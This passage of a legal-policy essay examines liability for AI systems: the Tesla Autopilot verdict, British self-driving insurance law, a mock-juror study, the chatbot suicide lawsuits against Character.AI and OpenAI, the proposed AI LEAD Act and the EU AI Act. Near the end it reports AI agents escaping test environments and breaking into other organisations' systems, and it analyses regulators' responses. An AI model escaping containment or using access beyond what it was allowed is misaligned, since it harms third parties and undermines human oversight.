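Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

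The argument about incentives appears most fully in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed with groups representing insurers and technology companies. Florida law judges a 2019 car by what was technically possible in 2019, and the brief argues that no car then on sale would have prevented this crash. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake needlessly and be hit from behind. If adding one safety feature exposes a manufacturer to liability for leaving out others, manufacturers may add fewer. This worry has some basis, because if McGee had done the same thing in a car with no driver assistance, its manufacturer would almost certainly owe nothing.

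The argument is weaker for the other two features. Tesla says that no car in 2019 combined all three, but since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera. Autopilot could already tell highways from other roads, since it applied the 45 mph limit only off the highway. Tesla could probably have blocked Autopilot off the highway with very little engineering work, though some drivers would have found the car less useful. It is much less certain that this would have saved Benavides Leon.

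The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out in its brief that the case went to trial only on strict liability, which requires no fault, while punitive damages require conduct comparable to manslaughter. It argues that Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings, and that the jury put most of the fault on the driver. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably Tesla's record of McGee's misuse, which gave the company specific reason to doubt that its warnings were working.

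### Supervising a car that seldom needs help

The order treats it as agreed that, in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. He needed only to look up. Over the previous three months, however, Tesla was better placed. It had a record of his strikeouts and controlled the software, and changing the software would also have protected people from every other inattentive Autopilot driver. Which party is better placed to prevent an accident can therefore depend on the precaution considered.

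The main reason for making responsibility follow control is that putting the whole loss on one party weakens the other's reasons to take care, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Drivers would still have some reason to be careful, because they also fear injury and prosecution. When the driver and manufacturer both have some control, each should answer for its own part. *Benavides* roughly follows this principle, though nothing in the evidence shows why Tesla's share should be 33% rather than 20% or 50%.

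The principle is hard to apply when the driver's control is mostly theoretical. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system in the Society of Automotive Engineers' classification, which means it can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA criticised Autopilot for taking over so much of the driving with such weak checks on the driver. People struggle to watch for a failure that rarely happens, and after many uneventful hours they come to trust the system.

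A better driver-assistance system can lead to more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a system needs the driver to intervene once every 100 hours, and an alert driver misses one intervention in 100. The car then crashes once every 10,000 hours. If an improved system needs intervention only once every 1,000 hours, but its bored driver misses one in five, the car crashes once every 5,000 hours, which is twice as often. These numbers are invented, and in reality the improvement may well outweigh the boredom. But because the system can affect how alert the driver is, it is not enough to point out that the driver could have intervened.

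The researcher Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how people put too much blame on the human closest to a failing machine, who absorbs it as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The blame can also determine whether anybody compensates the victim. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the claimant was a driver who had been drinking, and Tesla won, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Making drivers bear the losses from their own carelessness at least discourages it. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were standing beside a parked car and could do nothing about McGee's attention or Tesla's software.

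### The British rule: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. The victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victims, such as the manufacturer of a defective car.

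The rule closes a gap in ordinary motor insurance. British drivers must carry insurance with no upper limit for injuries to other people, but it covers only the driver's legal liability. If the car was driving itself, the person inside may have done nothing wrong. Without the 2018 Act, the victim might then have to bring an expensive product liability claim against a large company.

The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened only because they negligently let the car drive itself when it should not have. A policy can also exclude injuries to policyholders who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

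The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on this insurance rule by setting out who is responsible for how the car drives. A company, such as the carmaker or the software developer, must take responsibility for each type of car that the government authorises as self-driving. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how the car drives while the system is in control, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car needs help, it must ask the user-in-charge to take over and allow enough time to respond, which an alert 1.65 seconds before a collision would probably not do. The protection from criminal liability lasts until the response time runs out.

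The Act counts a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot call a car self-driving while relying on the person inside to prevent crashes. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could mislead people about whether a car can drive itself. NHTSA complained that the name "Autopilot" could mislead people in this way.

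If McGee had crashed in Britain, he would have counted as an ordinary driver, because Autopilot needs constant supervision. His compulsory insurance would still have compensated the victims in full, and his insurer could have sought a contribution from Tesla if the car was defective. The American victims are still waiting for Tesla's money more than seven years after the crash. Compensation in Britain would have been much smaller, though, because courts there award far less for injuries and rarely award punitive damages.

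If the car had been authorised and driving itself, the insurer would also have paid first, but the person in the driving seat would not have been at fault. To recover the money from the company, the insurer would have to prove a legal ground such as negligence or a defective product. If it failed, motorists would bear the loss through their premiums. But insurers have a better chance than most victims of proving such a claim, because they handle many crashes, can spot patterns and can afford experts.

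Britain has yet to put most of this system into practice. The insurance rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, and there were none when the 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024. Much of that Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

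### When jurors blame the machine itself

The Miami jury divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, but jurors may feel that the machine itself also deserves some blame. Research on how people blame automated cars has found no consistent pattern. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than usual when both it and the human made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

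Their own experiment of November 2026, with 199 American mock jurors, concerns generative AI rather than cars. Each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a set of deleted business files. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Finally, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, and a live calculator showed them the result of their verdict.

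Of the participants, 36% blamed the AI system at least once. They did so more often in scenarios that included the deployer among the causes, in about 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted files, compared with 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. Blaming the system can make its deployer look less responsible. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame its company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

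Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the system, one gave the system's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, so the deployer's rose from 40% to 40/85, or about 47%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. The table shows how these verdicts would divide a $100,000 loss under proportionate liability.

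| Where the AI system's 15% went | Victim / deployer / user | Victim receives if both pay | Victim receives if the user cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| To everyone in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| To the victim and the user | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money, the third verdict leaves the victim with $25,000 less than the first. The study's estimate of shifted blame is 73% with proportional scaling included and 27% without it, because of verdicts like the second. Courts often use proportional scaling to divide the share of a defendant who can't pay, so the lower figure is the better measure of bias against victims and users. The higher figure also matters if the law should treat an AI system like an employee, whose share of fault is assigned entirely to the employer.

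The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the financial result they want. Nguyen and colleagues expected participants who knew about a legal threshold, such as the 50% bar on a victim's claim, to move their percentages to the side that helped the victim. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but pooling them showed a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

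Those who crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, citing a safety assurance that was not in the case. This was a weak test of the rule that bars claims by victims who are even slightly at fault, because only 23% of verdicts in the relevant cases started close enough to that rule's threshold. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar the claim. The study was observational, so other differences between states may explain the result.

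These results bear on their proposal to hold careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable. One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a wealthy company so that the victim can collect everything from it. In the experiment, participants who learned of this rule had initially assigned the deployer no fault in 58 verdicts, and they changed only two of those verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues also note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability for negligence, make exceptions for hazardous substance spills.

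Real jurors might behave differently, because they hear witnesses and argue with one another. The participants were recruited from an online platform, read short descriptions and decided alone. The experiment also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that two companies can divide the loss by contract. So it cannot show how jurors would split the fault between a chatbot's developer and the business that uses it.

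The proposal would not cover Autopilot, but *Benavides* shows how much such a rule could change what a manufacturer owes. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation, less any deduction for McGee's settlement, instead of $42.6 million.

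## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide: the user's conduct and the developer's product

In *Benavides*, an inattentive user injured strangers, but when a chatbot user dies by suicide, the user is the victim. The developer can argue that the user's own conduct caused the death, and if that argument succeeds, the loss stays with the family. Bereaved parents have challenged this argument in two lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida and *Raine v. OpenAI* in California. In both, the developer also ran the chatbot, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame.

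Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play characters and was then rated for ages 12 and over. This account comes from his mother's complaint, whose allegations the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept as true at that stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Setzer became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, spent more time alone and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with the chatbot and died by suicide.

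His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She claimed that the app was defective and lacked warnings, that the defendants were negligent, and that they deceived users with chatbots that insisted they were real people.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations.

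### When software counts as a product

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, but Conway held that it was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

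This distinction lets a court avoid older rulings that books and video games are not products when their content inspires violence. But it is hard to apply to chatbots, because many of their human mannerisms consist of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, but a lawyer could make much the same argument about a violent video game sold without an age check.

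Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because strict liability applies only to products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the families will have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Courts have split on the same question for social media. One California judge found Facebook closer to a service, while another examined each platform's features separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the feature-by-feature approach as a way for plaintiffs to proceed without settling whether all software is a product.

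The classification makes only a modest difference under the test that weighs a design's risks against its utility, because that test already resembles negligence. It makes a bigger difference in California, where plaintiffs can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Plaintiffs can instead show that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense for AI, because the developer, not the family, has the test results.

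The families still have to identify a defect. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. No programmer wrote the harmful sentence, so there is no faulty line of code to show a jury. But developers decide how to train a model, whether to check users' ages and what the system should do when a user repeatedly mentions suicide.

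### Defences that leave the loss with the family

In its November 2025 answer in *Raine*, OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited everyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. This is a weak contractual defence, because minors can usually cancel their contracts and American courts rarely let manufacturers disclaim liability for physical injuries. An unenforced age limit also prevents little harm, and if the developer knows that many teenagers ignore it, the limit is evidence that the developer saw the risk.

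OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, but manufacturers are generally responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. In her complaint, Garcia alleges that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. According to another article in the National Law Review, the families suing OpenAI will probably argue that the company had already documented the danger.

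Even foreseeable misuse can reduce an award, by an amount that depends on the state. Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the user and 40% to the developer. The family would receive $4 million in California but nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claims by victims who are more than 50% at fault.

Causation is probably the companies' best defence. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act and held others liable only in special circumstances, such as when a hospital had custody of a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, but Conway held that a company has a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk that it creates and can control.

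Even if the company owed the user a duty, the family must still prove that the company's failure caused the death. OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Garcia attributes her son's decline to the app, but a jury would also have heard about his diagnosis. Nobody can know what either teenager would have done with a safer chatbot, so the families must rely on experts and the conversation records.

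The companies argue that chatbot output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She later refused to let it appeal immediately, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

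Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defence fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own system composes the answers. The Munich court, applying German law, made a similar point about Google's overviews.

### Settlements, new suits and a bankruptcy

Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so how the two companies divided the cost is not public. *Raine* continues, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated it with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that covered eight of the twelve, five of which concerned deaths. The users who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so parental controls could have helped at most two of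 them.

*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him by 1 December, and that whether ChatGPT is a product remained a central question. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In a separate federal case about a death, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the California courts. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a company may know different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk of harm to others, which matters to a failure-to-warn claim.

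These suits put pressure on developers even without a verdict. Chambers points out that a defendant with a winning legal argument may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments before trial. But careful developers face much of this burden too, so it encourages safety less reliably than damages do.

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. In a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.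 Unless the sale or other assets bring in more, creditors will recover less than 40% of what they are owed. A family with an unsettled claim would have to compete with the other creditors.

Two years earlier, Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire its founders. Garcia's complaint described what they left behind as "a shell of a company". Conway's ruling on Google resembled Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a richer party. She held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if, as Garcia alleged, it had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. Conway also allowed Garcia to argue that Google had knowingly assisted the sale of a defective product.

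### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would settle the classification question by making every AI system a product, much as the EU has done for software. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. Section 101 makes a developer liable if the claimant proves any of the following caused the harm:

- a lack of reasonable care in designing the system
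- a lack of reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
- a failure of the system to match an express promise about it
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took "all possible care"

The bill's definition of design covers training, testing, the choice of data and unexpected behaviour that emerges in the system. This reduces the difficulty Amodei described, since a family would not need to explain how the model produced a particular sentence. In a design case, a court could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. The bill also presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18, which would weaken the argument that a teenager needed no warning.

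It is less clear how strict the bill's strict liability would be. A claimant who alleges careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The bill doesn't require this for strict liability, but it also doesn't define "unreasonably dangerous". If courts defined the term by what consumers expect, strict liability would add much more to negligence than if they weighed risks against utility.

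A deployer is liable as a developer under section 102 if it substantially modifies the system without the developer's authorisation, or intentionally misuses it and so causes the harm. Using the system as the developer intended does not count as modification or misuse. Because "deployer" also includes people who use a system for personal purposes, a developer might try to present a user's conduct as intentional misuse by a deployer. That would bring back part of the defence in *Raine*, though the developer would still be liable for misuse it could foresee.

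Section 201 bars developers and deployers from using their terms to waive users' rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, and makes such clauses unenforceable. It also restricts what developers can put in contracts with deployers. OpenAI could still cite its terms as evidence of how it intended people to use ChatGPT, but not as a waiver of a family's claim.

Under section 302, a court must dismiss an innocent deployer from the case if the developer is also a defendant, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay in its place and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This gives deployers a reason to choose developers that are solvent or well insured. The rule would not have helped a family suing Character Technologies, which deployed its own product.

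But when the developer can pay, the bill gives the deployer little reason to take precautions, such as the $5,000 review in the earlier example. An American airline with a chatbot like Air Canada's might avoid a federal claim even though it could correct a wrong fare rule more cheaply than its supplier. State law could still hold the airline responsible, because the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it.

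If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion" that its conduct caused. This wording mixes joint and several liability with proportionate liability, and courts would have to decide which Congress meant.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft contains similar product liability provisions, but it is much broader and would also end Section 230's protection and override some state AI laws.

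### What the developer can and cannot see

One argument for making the developer pay is that holding users or parents liable is unlikely to prevent these deaths, because the threat of a loss is unlikely to influence somebody who is contemplating suicide and parents already have every reason to protect a child. Setzer's parents found him a therapist and took away his phone, but neither they nor the therapist knew what he was discussing with the chatbot. The developer had access to the conversations and could change the software for every user at once.

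The main objection is that the developer sees only the conversation. It does not know a user's medical history or what is happening at home, and it may not be able to tell despair from fiction, especially on an app built for role play. It would also have many users to check. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take trained staff 200,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,000 full-time employees. Most of those people will not attempt suicide, and some would stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them.

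This is a good argument against expecting the developer to prevent every death, but a weaker one against automatic precautions, such as ending a role play, refusing harmful requests or repeatedly directing the user to human help. These precautions cost little per conversation and don't require a diagnosis. Where they can prevent harm, the developer can probably do so at the lowest cost, while a family or doctor may be better placed to act on warning signs outside the conversation.

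Strict liability for every suicide linked to a chatbot would go too far. Suppose a chatbot contributes to four deaths a year but talks ten other people out of suicide. The developer would pay for the four deaths and receive nothing for the ten lives saved, so it might block all conversations about suicide. If it did, six more people would die each year overall. A rule that compares the chatbot with a reasonable alternative design avoids much of this problem, because the developer pays only for deaths that a better design would have prevented.

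On this approach, the most important allegation in *Raine* is that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages. If the families prove it, OpenAI cannot easily say that it could not have seen the danger, although it can still dispute whether a different response would have saved Adam. In *Garcia*, the developer could have taken one of the simplest precautions without recognising a crisis, by checking users' ages before letting them form relationships with its chatbots.

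## The EU AI Act: duties of providers and duties of deployers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists the precautions that each company in the supply chain must take before any harm occurs, whereas lawsuits over chatbots and car crashes divide a loss afterwards. A company that neglects these precautions can be fined even if nobody has been injured.

The Act bans a few practices and sets its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate duties.

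A company that commissions an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name can also be a "provider" under the Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People who use AI for purely private purposes, such as a job applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a CV, have no duties as deployers.

### One recruitment tool, three companies

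Suppose a software company fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on the company's own examples) to rank job applicants, and sells the resulting tool to a supermarket chain. Two companies then share the developer's role. The model maker is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the software company is the provider of a high-risk system. The supermarket chain is the deployer, and the applicants are third parties.

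The software company has the most to do. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, refers to a long series of other articles. Together they require the company to:

- manage the tool's risks throughout its life, including the risks of foreseeable misuse (Article 9)
- use relevant and representative data, and examine it for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation before the sale and keep it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18)
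- build in automatic logs, and keep those under its control (Articles 12 and 19)
- give deployers instructions that cover the tool's accuracy and known risks (Article 13)
- design the tool so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14)
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure (Article 15)
- run a quality management system (Article 17)
- correct, withdraw or recall a tool that falls short, and inform deployers (Article 20)
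- assess the tool against these requirements before selling it, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database (Articles 43 and 47 to 49)

The company must also give its contact details, meet accessibility rules and prove its compliance if a national authority asks. After the sale, Articles 72 and 73 require it to monitor the recruitment tool's performance and report serious incidents. The company assesses the tool itself, since biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require an outside assessor.

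Article 26 covers how the supermarket chain uses the tool. The chain must follow the instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the tool, and make sure any data it controls suits the tool's purpose. It must keep the logs for at least six months, tell workers and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace, and tell applicants that the tool helps decide who gets the job. If the chain has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and alert the software company and the authorities.

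It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a tool systematically ranked women below equally qualified men, that would probably count. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, but an ordinary supermarket does not have to.

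The model maker's duties apply whatever its customers build. Under Article 53, it must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the certification company Nemko, makers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

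### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the supermarket chain takes over the software company's duties if it sells or uses the tool under its own brand, unless a contract allocates them differently. It also takes them over if it substantially modifies the tool, for instance by retraining it on past hiring decisions in a way that undermines the original assessment.

A company can also become a provider by turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants probably changes the chatbot's intended purpose and so takes on every duty in Article 16. This makes some sense, because the chatbot's maker may not know that anyone is using it for hiring. But the employer is unlikely to know how the maker trained or tested the chatbot.

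The 2026 amendments are meant to close this gap. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One line in the terms of use may therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them. The line at least serves as a warning, and for most employers the cheapest precaution would be to buy a tool designed for recruitment.

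### Duties in force and duties postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. The EU argued that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's understanding of AI (weakened in 2026) |
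| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's powers over model makers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
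| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed provisions. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore does not require the software company to test its tool for bias or the supermarket chain to supervise it, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The model maker must already give the software company information about the model, and a tool that interviews applicants by chat must disclose that it is an AI system.

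If the software company sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, that copy and later ones of the same type stay exempt until the design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make the tool fairer. But it may not last long for a tool built on a general-purpose model, because replacing an outdated model will often be a significant change.

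### Fines, but no compensation

According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The cap is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and mid-sized companies.

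A software company with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most 3% of that, or €150,000, for skipping the bias tests. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €15,000, which is too little on its own to justify spending €50,000 on testing. This resembles Shavell's judgment-proof problem, because the penalty depends on the size of the company rather than on the harm, which increases with the number of applicants the tool ranks. Authorities can also take the tool off the market, which would probably worry a company with one product more than the fine.

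Fines go to public budgets, not to the applicants. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, can also reclaim its costs from the company when it finds a breach involving an AI system under its supervision. An applicant can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, but compensation depends on other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

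### The Commission's first inquiries

National authorities will supervise the software company and the supermarket chain, while the Commission supervises the model maker. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with these powers in reserve. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission's evaluations can extend to source code.

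OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be the first test of these powers. Both disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), each then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to leading model makers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

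On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may also have trouble learning about such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape in May.

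### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies' best legal defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation" focused on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are still in testing.

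The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Other parts of the Act support this reading. A company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which would be odd if the Act did not apply before release. Much of the work Article 55 requires is also of little use after release, because a company that first evaluates a model when it is already on sale has missed its best chance to fix it.

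Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. It probably does not cover agents that broke into real companies' servers, because the companies testing them did not plan the break-ins. The Commission would have an easier case if a model involved was already on sale in the EU, since testing it would no longer come before release.

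People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That may be the Commission's most promising argument, because it would penalise the company for failing to foresee the danger while leaving the test itself exempt. The argument is weaker for a model that a company uses only in its own offices outside the EU and never sells, because such a model may never reach the EU market in the legal sense. The exemption is clearly worded but the duty is broad, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

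The research exemption is too wide under the cheapest-preventer principle. Before release, no deployer or customer can take precautions, and the victims do not know about the test, so only the developer can prevent the harm. The exemption spares laboratories paperwork for experiments that affect nobody else, but an agent with a route to the internet can affect people outside the laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. This would be a small burden for tests that don't need the internet.

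### Do the duties fall on the right companies?

The Act's division of duties is mostly sensible for a finished product. It can require the developer to test the system and the deployer to review its use, whereas if only one of them were strictly liable, the other may not take precautions. The Act can also be enforced without a victim suing, which matters in recruitment because rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected.

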